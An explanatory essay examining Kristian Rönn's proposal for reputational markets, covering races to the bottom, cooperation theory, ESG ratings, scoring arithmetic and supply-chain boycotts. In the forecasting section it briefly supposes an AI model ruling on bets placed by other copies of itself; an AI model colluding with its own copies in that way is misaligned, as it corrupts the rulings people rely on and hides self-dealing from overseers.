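# Kristian Rönn's proposal for reputational markets

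## The problem Rönn wants to solve and why he turns to reputation

Kristian Rönn, a Swedish entrepreneur, proposes "reputational markets" to stop competition from rewarding harmful conduct. People would bet on the good and harm that a named company will do, and a formula would combine their forecasts into one public score. Doing business with a low-scoring company would lower a firm's own score, which would give suppliers and investors a reason to avoid such companies.

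Rönn worked in 2013 and 2014 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with catastrophic risks. He later founded Normative, whose software calculates companies' greenhouse gas emissions. In the podcast interview *Darwinian Demons* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), he says he chose climate because governments were already negotiating about it, while the press still illustrated AI risk with pictures of Terminators. His book, *The Darwinian Trap*, came out in September 2024. He condensed it into three posts on the web forum LessWrong, the last of which, "The Great Bootstrap", sets out his proposal for reputational markets. He now runs Lucid Computing, which builds ways to verify where and how AI workloads run, according to the page *Lucid Computing* by MATS, a research fellowship.

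### Races to the bottom

Rönn wants to solve the race to the bottom, a form of competition in which each party drops a safeguard because rivals who drop it would otherwise win. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the first of the three posts, he illustrates it with fishers who share a fish stock under a quota. Each fisher can keep to the quota or exceed it, and so can the others, which gives four outcomes.

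| | Others keep to the quota | Others overfish |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps to the quota | Fish stocks last for everyone | The player faces depletion; the others gain in the short term |
| Player overfishes | The player gains in the short term; the others face depletion | Stocks collapse quickly and everyone loses in the long term |

The player does better by overfishing, whichever column the others choose. If the others keep to the quota, the player can land a bigger catch at their expense. If they overfish, the stock will collapse anyway, and restraint only means a smaller share of the last good catches. (This second step assumes, though Rönn doesn't say so, that one player's restraint cannot save the stock.) Everyone reasons the same way, so they all end up in the bottom right-hand corner, worse off than if they had all kept to the quota. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium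 because no player can gain by changing course alone, and they call it inefficient because another outcome would be better for everyone. Rönn's real-world example is the Grand Banks cod fishery, where overfishing destroyed the stock and devastated the local industry.

Rönn reasons about AI laboratories in the same way. He says in Clearer Thinking that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, but that none of them signed an open letter from around the same time that called for a pause in development. Rönn argues that a laboratory that paused alone would find it harder to attract capital and talent, and the others would win. He adds that each laboratory thinks of itself as the good one, so it can see doing fewer safety tests in order to win as good for safety.

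Rönn's main example is the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman. The board was meant to guard the organisation's mission, but Microsoft provided the money, and Altman could threaten to take the best staff with him to Microsoft. Rönn concludes that money wins. The episode does suggest that a funder and staff who are able to leave have considerable leverage over a board. It is weaker evidence about pausing AI development, because by Rönn's own account the dispute was about Altman's honesty with the board. A laboratory head might also refuse to pause out of a sincere belief that the benefits outweigh the danger. Unlike fishers, who can at least agree on what they would lose if the sea were empty, AI developers disagree about the size of the harm, and a payoff matrix cannot resolve that disagreement.

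Rönn calls the force behind such races a Darwinian demon, meaning a selection pressure that rewards behaviour harmful to others. He means selection fairly literally. He says it requires variation among competitors, different rates of survival, and a way for winning traits to persist, and he thinks companies meet all three conditions. For example, one social media platform gains users through infinite scrolling, its rivals copy the feature, and soon the whole industry has it. His other examples include cancer cells, tax havens and grade inflation.

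Rönn's definition is a little loose. In writing, he also describes the behaviour as short-sighted, but Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, pointed out that a predator can harm its prey and still prosper indefinitely if it does not eat them all. Rönn accepted this. His scheme needs the broader definition, harm to others, because a company may pollute at a profit for decades without damaging itself.

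Rönn writes that people blame fraud or pollution on "bad apples" when they should examine the orchard. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, an interview from December 2024, he describes the pressures he saw as a chief executive. The board presses the executive for revenue, investors press the board, and those investors have investors of their own. An executive who resists may be replaced by someone who won't. He and Rutt also discuss the bank Wells Fargo. Its staff opened accounts without customers' consent because their bonuses, and sometimes their jobs, depended on sales targets for new accounts, which would have stayed in place if the bank had only dismissed the staff responsible.

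This is in some tension with a plan to publish scores for named companies, which looks much like naming and shaming. Rönn's best reply would be that the scores are meant to change the payoffs. If a company loses suppliers because of a low score, even an executive who cares only about revenue has a reason to behave.

### Five routes to cooperation

Rönn looks to evolutionary theory for a way out of the trap. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from a problem much like the fishery. A cooperator gives up *c* to provide someone else with a benefit *b*, and a defector does neither. In a population of *N* individuals, of whom *i* cooperate, the average payoff is *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c* for each cooperator and *bi*/(*N* − 1) for each defector.

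Suppose that in a group of ten individuals, cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and provides a benefit of 3 to others. If all ten cooperate, each earns 2. If one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other nine drop to about 1.67. Defectors do better than cooperators in every mixture, so they multiply until nobody cooperates and everybody earns nothing. Cooperation lasts only if another mechanism supports it. Nowak, a mathematical biologist, describes five such mechanisms, each with a condition that the costs and benefits must meet.

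| Mechanism | How it works | Nowak's condition | What Rönn does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives help one another because they share genes | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness | Rejects it as confined to families |
| Direct reciprocity | Two parties who keep meeting return each other's help | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting | Rejects it as confined to individual exchanges |
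| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters and help their neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Rejects it as effective only in small groups |
| Group (or multi-level) selection | Groups of cooperators outgrow groups of defectors | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups | Keeps it, as rule by a central power |
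| Indirect reciprocity | People help those who have a reputation for helping | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | Keeps it, as a global reputation system |

With the numbers above, *c*/*b* is one third, so brothers (relatedness 1/2) would help each other but cousins (1/8) would not. Strangers would cooperate if they knew one another's reputations more than a third of the time.

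Rönn's reasons for rejecting kin selection and direct reciprocity agree with Nowak's account. Direct reciprocity already operates between companies that trade with each other year after year, but it doesn't help a bystander who breathes their fumes and has no favour to return. Rönn's reason for rejecting network reciprocity is mistaken, because Nowak's condition depends on how many neighbours each individual has, not on the size of the whole population. A network of millions could meet this condition if each member dealt with only a few others.

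Rönn departs further from Nowak on multi-level selection. He first describes it correctly, as cooperative groups outcompeting less cooperative ones, but then says that among humans it arises when a dominant global actor penalises defectors through a monopoly on violence. Nowak's model has no such actor. In it, groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each time a group splits, another dies out. Nowak also writes that punishment can raise the level of cooperation but "is not a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation", because every model of punishment so far has relied on one of the actual mechanisms. A world government would be a single group with no rivals, so there could be no selection between groups.

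On a charitable reading, central force is itself a product of group selection. Tribes and states that policed their members may have beaten those that did not, much as bodies that suppress cancer outlast bodies that don't, a comparison Rönn draws himself. He also told The Jim Rutt Show that he had simplified Nowak's scheme to arrive at two main mechanisms. The choice he offers between central force and dispersed reputation is a sensible political distinction, but it doesn't come from Nowak's biology.

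Indirect reciprocity is a better fit. Nowak's condition that reputations sustain cooperation only if enough people know them is an argument for a public score. But in Nowak's model, someone who refuses to help a defector avoids a sacrifice, whereas a chip maker that refuses a disreputable customer loses a sale. Companies therefore need a reward for refusing such customers or a penalty for accepting them. Rönn's rule provides the penalty by lowering the score of anyone who deals with a low scorer.

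Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) studied a similar rule in *Stern-Judging*. They simulated populations whose social norms evolve, and the norm that emerged gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad individual and a good one to anyone who refuses. Unlike Rönn's rule, it also gives a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help a good individual. The model used multi-level selection, so it combined the two mechanisms that Rönn places at opposite ends of a spectrum. The result is encouraging for the logic of Rönn's rule, but the model leaves out the contracts and shareholders that companies have to consider.

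### Why not a world government?

A state can end a race to the bottom by force. Fishers respect a quota when breaking it means a fine or prison, and Rönn grants that this works. But he argued on The Jim Rutt Show that it moves the problem up a level, because states then compete with one another and have no authority above them. The United Nations cannot fill that role because it has no means of enforcement. His example is the International Criminal Court's case against Vladimir Putin, who has visited countries that were required by treaty to arrest him and left without being arrested. His counterexample is the European Union, whose members voluntarily gave up some sovereignty because access to the single market was worth it, whereas the UN has never had a comparable benefit to offer.

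Rönn worries more about a world government strong enough to enforce its rules than about a weak one, because no outside power could remove a strong one if it turned tyrannical. He illustrates the danger with a thought experiment from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom asks what follows if there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation. One conceivable safeguard is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when the feed looks suspicious. Rönn thinks a government would become like this if its only purpose were to prevent catastrophe.

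Rönn says that Bostrom meant to provoke debate and was not recommending the panopticon, which is right but slightly understates how seriously Bostrom takes the idea. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the idea, quotes a passage in which Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would give "a considerable reason in favor" of them, and a stronger one the more likely it is that the world is vulnerable. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that he also concedes "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". Bostrom therefore leaves open whether some dangers are bad enough to justify the tags, a question Rönn would like to avoid.

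Rönn hopes reputation can achieve what a world government would, without creating one. No company makes an advanced product alone, so the firms it depends on could discipline it by refusing to work with it. Such a boycott may not hold without a central enforcer, a doubt Rönn has voiced himself. When Rutt suggested a pact under which all states would open their factories to inspection, Rönn replied that some would take it less seriously over time, for the sake of security or competitive advantage, unless somebody forced them to comply. Rutt proposed that the other states could cut off all trade with a violator, and Rönn recognised this as indirect reciprocity. His doubt also applies to companies, because a supplier that quietly keeps serving the boycotted company gets the business its rivals have turned away.

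Rönn says that reputational markets are not a "silver bullet" and that the world needs both central and decentralised mechanisms. He has used his time and contacts to help with the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He would also welcome more global authority over shared problems such as nuclear weapons, if it were democratic and built with great care.

### Betting on beliefs

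The forecasts behind the score would come from a variant of the prediction market, a market in which people bet on future events. For example, a contract might pay one dollar if a certain oil company has a major spill next year, and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 20 cents, the price implies that the chance of a spill is about 20 per cent. A trader who thinks the chance is 30 per cent expects each contract to be worth 30 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent sells, which pushes it down. At the end of the year, a ruling called the resolution settles whether the spill happened, and holders either collect a dollar per contract or lose their stake. Because traders make money by forecasting well and lose it by forecasting badly, they have a reason to look for good information and bet honestly.

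Rönn says he was inspired by futarchy, a form of government devised by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), Hanson describes a system in which voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. Hanson told Clearer Thinking that democracy pools values and information at once but pools information badly, so he would keep the vote on values and replace only the part that estimates what is true.

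Rönn keeps this division of labour but moves it from policies to companies, and the move costs him something. Hanson designed futarchy for a government, which can put a policy into effect once the market has favoured it. A market in company conduct has no government behind it, so Rönn must find some other way to make the forecasts matter. Hence Rönn has three principles where Hanson's slogan has two parts:

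1. Establish which outcomes people value.
2. Predict which actions will bring those outcomes about.
3. Give companies an incentive to take those actions.

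## How the reputational score would be calculated

### From values to measures

A reputational market would begin with what people value for its own sake. At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, Rönn said crudely that he did not care about carbon emissions, meaning that they matter only because of what they do to beings who can suffer or flourish. To find people's intrinsic values, he suggests asking "why" until the answers run out. A food bank volunteer might say that she wants to help people in need and, when asked why, that she values dignity and equality for their own sake.

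Anyone who registered in the market might have to complete a survey about what they value. Rönn points to one by Spencer Greenberg with more than 2,100 participants. Personal agency ranked first, with 37 per cent rating it very important, while reducing global suffering ranked fifteenth, with 19 per cent. Participants might therefore give little weight to global catastrophes, which the scheme is meant to prevent. Rönn also says the survey results could be viewed as "humanity's collective value function", but people who sign up for a betting market are not a random sample of humanity, and he proposes no correction for this.

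Participants would then propose ways to measure each value. For well-being, they might suggest asking people to rate their own lives from one to ten. For freedom, they might suggest the Freedom House Index, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. The collective value function is the resulting list of outcomes, with a weight for each.

Rönn would attach several measures to each value because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to improve it. If self-reported health were the only measure of health, a company could gain by persuading people to overstate how healthy they are. Faking life expectancy, disease rates, access to healthcare and anonymous mental health surveys all at once would be much harder.

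Most of these measures describe countries, but the market has to score companies. One can learn very little about a particular Norwegian oil firm from Norway's life expectancy. Somebody must turn each measure into a question about a company, such as how many years of healthy life people will lose to its pollution. That requires a model of cause and effect, which a survey of values can't provide.

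### The BigOil calculation

Rönn illustrates the arithmetic with an invented company, BigOil Inc. Traders bet on how many tonnes of greenhouse gases it will emit in 2025, and their bets give a probability for each range of outcomes. The expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. In his example, emissions have a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 5 million tonnes and a 90 per cent chance of being at least 0.01 million tonnes, and the expected value is 0.3 million tonnes.

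These figures are consistent, but more than four fifths of the forecast comes from the unlikely outcome. A 5 per cent chance of 5 million tonnes contributes 0.25 million tonnes. If traders put that chance at 6 per cent, the forecast would rise by about a sixth. The score therefore depends heavily on how well traders judge rare events.

For health, Rönn first suggests a question about deaths from unsafe working conditions, but his calculation uses 1,053 years of healthy life lost to pollution. (A market that wanted to convert deaths into healthy years would also need to estimate how long the victims would otherwise have lived in good health.) He gives a million tonnes of carbon a weight of 5 per cent and a thousand healthy years a weight of 10 per cent:

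0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.10 = 0.015 + 0.1053 = 0.1203

This number rises with harm, although Rönn treats a low score as bad everywhere else. A working system would have to correct this, for instance by subtracting harms and adding benefits, which would give BigOil −0.1203 before counting any benefits. Misreading a scale's direction can be costly. *The salience of ESG ratings for stock pricing*, by Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, found that when the rating agency Sustainalytics inverted its scale, some investors bought shares they wrongly believed it had upgraded and sold others they wrongly believed it had downgraded.

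Rönn's formula also counts total harm, so a huge, careful company could score worse than a small, reckless one. Dividing by output would correct this, but a polluter could then double its emissions without losing reputation if it also doubled its output. Rönn does not choose between total harm and harm per unit of output.

### How much depends on the weights

The percentages in the BigOil example work as exchange rates between harms. If a thousand healthy years count for twice as much as a million tonnes of carbon, one healthy year is worth 2,000 tonnes. To produce that figure, survey participants would have to say how much of one harm they would accept to avoid a given amount of another, not just whether health is "very important".

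The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second firm is expected to emit 2 million tonnes of carbon and cause the loss of 100 years of healthy life. The table shows total harm, so a higher number is worse.

| | Rönn's weights (carbon 5%, health 10%) | Weights swapped (carbon 10%, health 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| BigOil: 0.3 million tonnes, 1,053 years | 0.1203 | 0.083 |
| Second firm: 2 million tonnes, 100 years | 0.11 | 0.205 |

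With Rönn's weights, the second firm has a slightly better reputation than BigOil. With the weights swapped and the same forecasts, the second firm scores as about two and a half times as harmful as BigOil. A much smaller change in the weights would also reverse the order. Rönn counts a thousand healthy years twice as heavily as a million tonnes of carbon, and BigOil ranks as the worse firm only if that ratio is above about 1.8.

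### Would it improve on ESG ratings?

Investors can already buy ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Rönn considers these ratings a failure. He writes that different agencies' ratings of the same companies have an average correlation of only 54 per cent, with some as low as 13.9 per cent, whereas credit ratings correlate at 94 to 96 per cent. He attributes the disagreement to arbitrary weights. For example, Refinitiv gives greenhouse gas emissions a weight of 0.002, while Sustainalytics gives them 0.048.

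Rönn's average is correct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54. The lowest correlation between any two agencies' overall ratings was 0.38, so Rönn's 13.9 per cent must refer to something else. The paper gives 99 per cent for credit ratings. Rönn's range matches CFA Institute's *ESG Ratings* (2021), an analysis of more than 400 companies. All these sources support his contrast between ESG and credit ratings. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), from ICMA, a trade body for capital markets, also supports it, reporting that correlations are still typically low.

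Rönn's explanation is weaker. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated the weight that each agency gave each category, and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56 per cent):** agencies assess the same thing differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope (38 per cent):** agencies count different things. One may include lobbying while another leaves it out.
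- **Weight (6 per cent):** agencies attach different importance to the same things.

The weights Rönn quotes match these estimates, but differences in weight explain very little of the disagreement. The estimates do support another of his complaints, that ESG ratings reward policies and promises over results. Refinitiv's weight for greenhouse gas policies was 0.047, more than twenty times its weight for emissions.

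The small share of disagreement that comes from weights is partly good news for Rönn, because a betting market could reduce disagreement about measurement but cannot settle weights. Everyone who bets on BigOil's emissions is forecasting the same figure, which a single resolution will settle, whereas the six agencies use their own private methods and have no common target.

Somebody must still choose the figure and establish what it was. Berg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between agencies' assessments of whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board, which should be clear from public records. Traders would try to predict the official ruling, including its errors. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. Rönn's use of several measures for each value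 would reduce this danger, but it would also require setting more weights.

Values account for more than 6 per cent of the disagreement between ESG ratings, because leaving a category out is much like giving it a weight of zero, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge. On that view, 44 per cent of the disagreement concerns what should count and for how much. Credit agencies avoid most of this disagreement because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default. In a later article of his own, also called *Aggregate Confusion* (2025), Berg expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no such single measurable outcome. The total score in a reputational market would also lack one, although each bet would have its own.

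### Trading one harm against another

On The Jim Rutt Show, Jim Rutt raised with Rönn the problem of comparing different kinds of harm. Suppose an AI company sells face-recognition software to China and also has a one in a hundred chance each year of creating an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal. Traders can estimate the likelihood of each, but no bet can settle how many sales of surveillance software are as bad as a small chance of extinction. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each harm, and Rutt expected different people to produce different totals.

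Rönn agreed that there is no perfect way to weigh different outcomes against each other, but suggested two methods. One is to ask participants directly how much they value, for example, a happy life compared with lower carbon emissions. The other is to have them rank the outcomes of bets and derive weights from their rankings, much as health economists ask people how many years of life they would give up to be cured of blindness. If someone considers eight years with sight as good as ten years without it, a year of blindness counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, so blindness has a disability weight of 0.2.

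A ranking alone would not be enough to calculate the score, because it would not show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. If a person would rather prevent a thousand lost years than a million tonnes of carbon, the market would have to vary the amounts until they changed their mind. Such comparisons are also easier in health, where people can imagine both conditions as part of their own lives. Few people can imagine both mass surveillance in another country and human extinction that way.

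Rönn also suggested letting several reputational markets compete. He would take similar scores as a sign that the markets were working well, just as bookmakers tend to agree on the odds of a football match. Rutt replied that bookmakers agree because of arbitrage, the chance to make a riskless profit from a difference in prices. If one bookmaker charges 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if Arsenal win, and another charges 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if they don't, a gambler can buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Gamblers keep doing this until the prices come into line. But two reputational markets with identical forecasts could still disagree about BigOil, with one scoring it badly because its participants care more about health and the other scoring it well because its participants care more about the climate, and there would be no opposing bets to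 buy that would bring the scores together.

Rönn conceded that values cannot be checked the way a physical fact can. Anyone who doubts the height of the Eiffel Tower can measure it, he said, but with values one would to some degree have to trust the wisdom of the crowd. This is a weak replacement for measurement, because a crowd estimates a height well only when individual errors cancel out around the true figure, as they tend to do, while an average of people's values is only a compromise between them.

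Arbitrage could still make competing markets' forecasts converge. A market could publish those forecasts and let users apply their own weights, much as Berg and colleagues suggest that investors obtain the underlying ESG indicators and choose their own scope and weights. This would show disagreement more openly, but it would weaken Rönn's scheme, which needs a company's suppliers and investors to agree on who has a bad reputation.

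### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Rönn himself mentioned Arrow's impossibility theorem to Rutt as one of the obstacles. It concerns methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent collective ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters, no such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It works for any rankings that the voters may have.
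2. If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
3. The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
4. No single voter dictates the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking of harms. Suppose one participant ranks emissions worst, then workplace deaths, then surveillance. Another ranks deaths worst, then surveillance, then emissions. A third ranks surveillance worst, then emissions, then deaths. By two votes to one, emissions are worse than deaths, deaths are worse than surveillance, and surveillance is worse than emissions, so the majority ranking has no worst harm.

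The theorem therefore shows that no method of combining participants' rankings of harms can meet every condition if the market has no other information. A method that breaks one condition can still be usable. A points system, for instance, always gives a result, but adding a third harm to the list can change the order of the other two.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out averaging numerical weights, because weights show how strongly people hold their preferences as well as how they order them. If BigOil scored worse than another firm under every participant's own weights, it would also score worse under the average. But averaging assumes that a weight of 10 per cent means the same to everyone, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who cares somewhat more about the climate than about health can shift the average further towards the climate by giving it all their weight. The theorem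 does not apply to the forecasts, because traders are estimating facts, not combining preferences.

### Making companies disclose the facts

A bet on BigOil's emissions is useless if BigOil never publishes them. Rönn suspects the market could give it an incentive to publish them. Participants would vote on which information would most change their forecasts, such as an independently audited emissions report or the capacity of the company's drilling equipment. If BigOil published one of these, its score would rise temporarily, by an amount based on the votes. If it didn't publish them, its score could fall, and the penalty would grow as the ruling approached.

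The penalty would have to be large, because a company would do better to stay silent if it expected an honest report to lower its score by more than the maximum penalty. But a large penalty would also hurt companies that stay silent for harmless reasons, such as the cost of an audit or the need to protect a trade secret, and rivals could vote to demand those secrets. Some ESG agencies already have a similar rule. Berg and colleagues learned that these agencies deny a company a good mark on any question it leaves unanswered, however well it performs. Rönn's bonus is also in tension with his complaint that companies raise their ESG ratings by producing long reports, although his voters would at least choose which facts were worth reporting.

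On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt improvised an addition to the proposal. Traders would bet on how much oil BP will sell in 2030 and, separately, on whether BP will publish good enough data to settle the first bet. If it does not, everyone who bet on sales would get their money back, but the forecast about disclosure could still count towards BP's score. Rönn welcomed the idea and said that his book describes similar side bets, including some on who supplies whom.

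The pairing would warn the public about secrecy before the deadline, but it would also distort the sales forecast. Because the sales bet pays out only if BP discloses, traders need to consider only the cases where it does. A company is more likely to publish figures on a harm such as toxic waste when they are good, so the forecast would make a secretive company look cleaner than it is. The market would have to give the disclosure bet enough weight to make up for this.

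Somebody must also check what companies publish. In his example, Rönn calls for an independent audit but does not say who would appoint or pay the auditor. If the company pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. If the market pays, it needs a budget and a way to get access to the company's records. Rönn told Rutt that his system is attractive because no central authority decides what is true. That may hold for the forecasts, but the auditors and whoever rules on the bets would have a good deal of central authority.

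### Who would make all the forecasts?

A useful system would need many forecasts. Scoring 1,000 companies on 20 outcomes each would take 20,000 a year, and few people would bet on workplace deaths at an obscure manufacturer unless someone paid them to.

AI systems have made this much more practical since Rönn published his proposal in 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly runs contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasters, or bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters,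 who are people with an exceptional forecasting record.

The contests also give a rough idea of the cost. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the 111 bots that Metaculus did not run competed for $50,000 in prizes. That is about $170 per question, so 20,000 questions a year would cost about $3.4 million at the same rate. The professionals answered only 99 of the questions. Some questions were close to what Rönn needs, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

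A market would need a way to give the best bots more influence, because having many bots would not be enough to make it accurate. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by about 12 points. In principle, betting gives the best bots more influence because bad forecasters run out of money.

The bots may not do as well on Rönn's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions and that AI forecasters rely on existing market prices. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but *The Copier Line* gives some support to its claim about prices. Of 527 forecasters on the ForecastBench test, none demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown. Forecasters in a new market on corporate harm would have no earlier price to copy.

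Rare disasters are another difficulty because they can dominate a score, as in the BigOil example. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

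The $3.4 million also excludes the work of writing the questions and ruling on the answers. If each ruling took an expert one day, 20,000 rulings would take about 90 people a full year. AI systems could do some of this work too, but the market would need a way to prevent a model from ruling on bets placed by other copies of itself.

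## How a low score would cost a company business

Under Rönn's proposal, dealing with a low-scoring company would lower a firm's own score, because the company could otherwise ignore a bad forecast about itself. Rönn also describes this as a penalty for failing to sanction others, so a supplier could lose reputation without doing any harm itself.

Rönn doesn't say how far a score should fall. Suppose that four fifths of a firm's score came from its own conduct and one fifth from the score of its main customer. Every firm in a chain earns 80 out of 100 for its own conduct, except the last one, which scores 20 overall. Its supplier then gets 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. The supplier's own supplier gets 77.6, and the next firm gets 79.5, so a firm three steps away loses only about half a point.

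If half of each firm's score came from its customer's score, the penalties would be 30, 15 and 7.5 points. Distant firms would then take notice, but they would also take a good deal of blame for a company they had never dealt with. The designers would have to choose between blaming distant firms this much and giving them little reason to care, and decide whether a firm that sells a low scorer 1 per cent of its output should lose as many points as one that sells it half.

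### Governance nodes

Rönn expects refusal to be powerful because value chains are long. He gives the example of Andy George, a YouTuber who spent six months and $1,500 making a chicken sandwich from scratch. More advanced products depend on far more people, and Rönn uses the term "governance node" for any member of the value chain whose refusal to cooperate could halt a project. He told Clearer Thinking that every essential part of the chain has, in a sense, a vote on whether the project goes ahead, though this vote is really a veto because one refusal would be enough to stop it.

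George's sandwich experiment shows that a sandwich shop needs millers, but not that it needs any particular miller. If one refuses to serve it, the shop can buy flour from another, so a boycott would cut off its supply only if every miller joined. If there are ten millers and each has a 90 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all ten join is only 35 per cent. With two millers it would be 81 per cent. Rönn's better examples are materials that few firms can provide, such as uranium and specialised computer chips.

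A firm with few competitors may also have more reason to protect its reputation. *Professionals of trust*, by Lie-Panis, André and Miton, models a market in which buyers pay before they can check quality. Buyers can deal directly with suppliers, or go through intermediaries who monitor suppliers and lose customers if they let a bad product through. A seller stays honest if it cares enough about future sales compared with the money it could save by cheating today.

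In the model, the highest discount rate at which an intermediary still bothers to monitor is

(number of suppliers ÷ number of intermediaries) × rate at which buyers arrive × (commission − monitoring cost) ÷ monitoring cost.

If there are a quarter as many intermediaries as suppliers, each intermediary handles four times as many sales as it would if the numbers were equal, so it can discount the future four times as steeply and still stay reliable. This supports Rönn's idea of concentrating on a few important firms.

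However, buyers in the model leave because they received a bad product. A chip maker that serves a reckless customer may still make excellent chips, and its other customers don't have that reason to leave. Buyers in the model can also switch to another intermediary. If a firm is the only source of something essential, it can stop a project by refusing to supply it, but its customers can't easily punish it if it keeps supplying the project.

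### The supplier's choice

Whether a supplier drops a low-scoring customer will depend on what it expects other firms to do. Suppose the customer brings in $4 billion a year, and the supplier also has a partner worth $30 billion a year that might leave if the supplier's score fell.

| Chance that the partner leaves | Expected loss from keeping the customer | Loss from dropping the customer | Supplier's choice |
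|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 billion | $4 billion | Keep the customer |
| 20% | $6 billion | $4 billion | Drop the customer |

Dropping the customer becomes the better choice when the risk exceeds about 13 per cent, the point at which the expected loss from keeping it equals the $4 billion lost by dropping it. That threshold would be much lower if the supplier could replace the customer. If it could sell the same goods elsewhere for $3.5 billion, dropping the customer would cost only $0.5 billion, and a risk of 2 per cent would be enough to justify doing so.

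The partner has to make a similar calculation about its own partners. Dealing with a low scorer carries a high risk if firms expect each other to punish such dealings, and a low risk if they expect each other to carry on as usual, so each firm does best to do what it expects the others to do. Either punishment or business as usual can therefore sustain itself, even with exactly the same forecasts and scores.

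Rönn accepts that it is a problem if each firm cares about its score only when the next firm in the value chain does. On The Jim Rutt Show he compared this to an endless set of nesting dolls. Some member of the chain has to care for its own reasons, and Jim Rutt thought that finding one would be the hard part.

The anchor could start a boycott without persuading everybody. In the example above, it would only have to raise the supplier's estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 14. Rönn hopes that sanctions will eventually become the default, much as people know they will be shunned if they commit murder. But a boycott that starts this way can also end after another small change in expectations.

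### Finding out who supplies whom

Secrecy would weaken the penalty. If the supplier had a 50 per cent chance of hiding its dealings, a 20 per cent risk would fall to 10 per cent and the supplier would keep the customer. Rönn told Clearer Thinking that his approach needs supply chains to be much more transparent than they are today.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn suggested side bets about who supplies whom, such as which firms supply OpenAI. If OpenAI's score then fell because of a feared terrorist attack, traders would know which other firms shared some of the responsibility. Anyone who could work out a hidden relationship from shipping records or company accounts would profit from the bets.

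Somebody would still need to prove the relationship before the market could pay out, and that might never happen if the secret is well kept. Employees with access to confidential contracts would be the most likely to win, so the market could end up paying them to breach confidentiality. Innocent firms could also suffer. If traders put a 40 per cent chance on a relationship that doesn't exist, the market must either lower the alleged supplier's score on suspicion or wait for proof that may never come. Lowering the score would at least give the firm a reason to let outsiders inspect its records.

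### Pension funds as the anchor

Rutt suggested consumers as a possible anchor. Rönn agreed that they might work, but his main candidate is pension funds, which have money in every part of the economy and a duty to the public. He argues that a fund responsible for somebody's pension in 30 years should make sure the world still exists then.

Rönn writes that pension funds in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, manage $51 trillion, probably about half of the world's total. The dollar figure is now too low. IPE, a publication for pension investors, reports preliminary OECD data showing that pension plan assets grew 11.7 per cent in 2025, to $70.3 trillion. According to the OECD, retirement assets had already reached $66.7 trillion in 2021, although that includes public reserve funds. Rönn may have used an older or narrower count.

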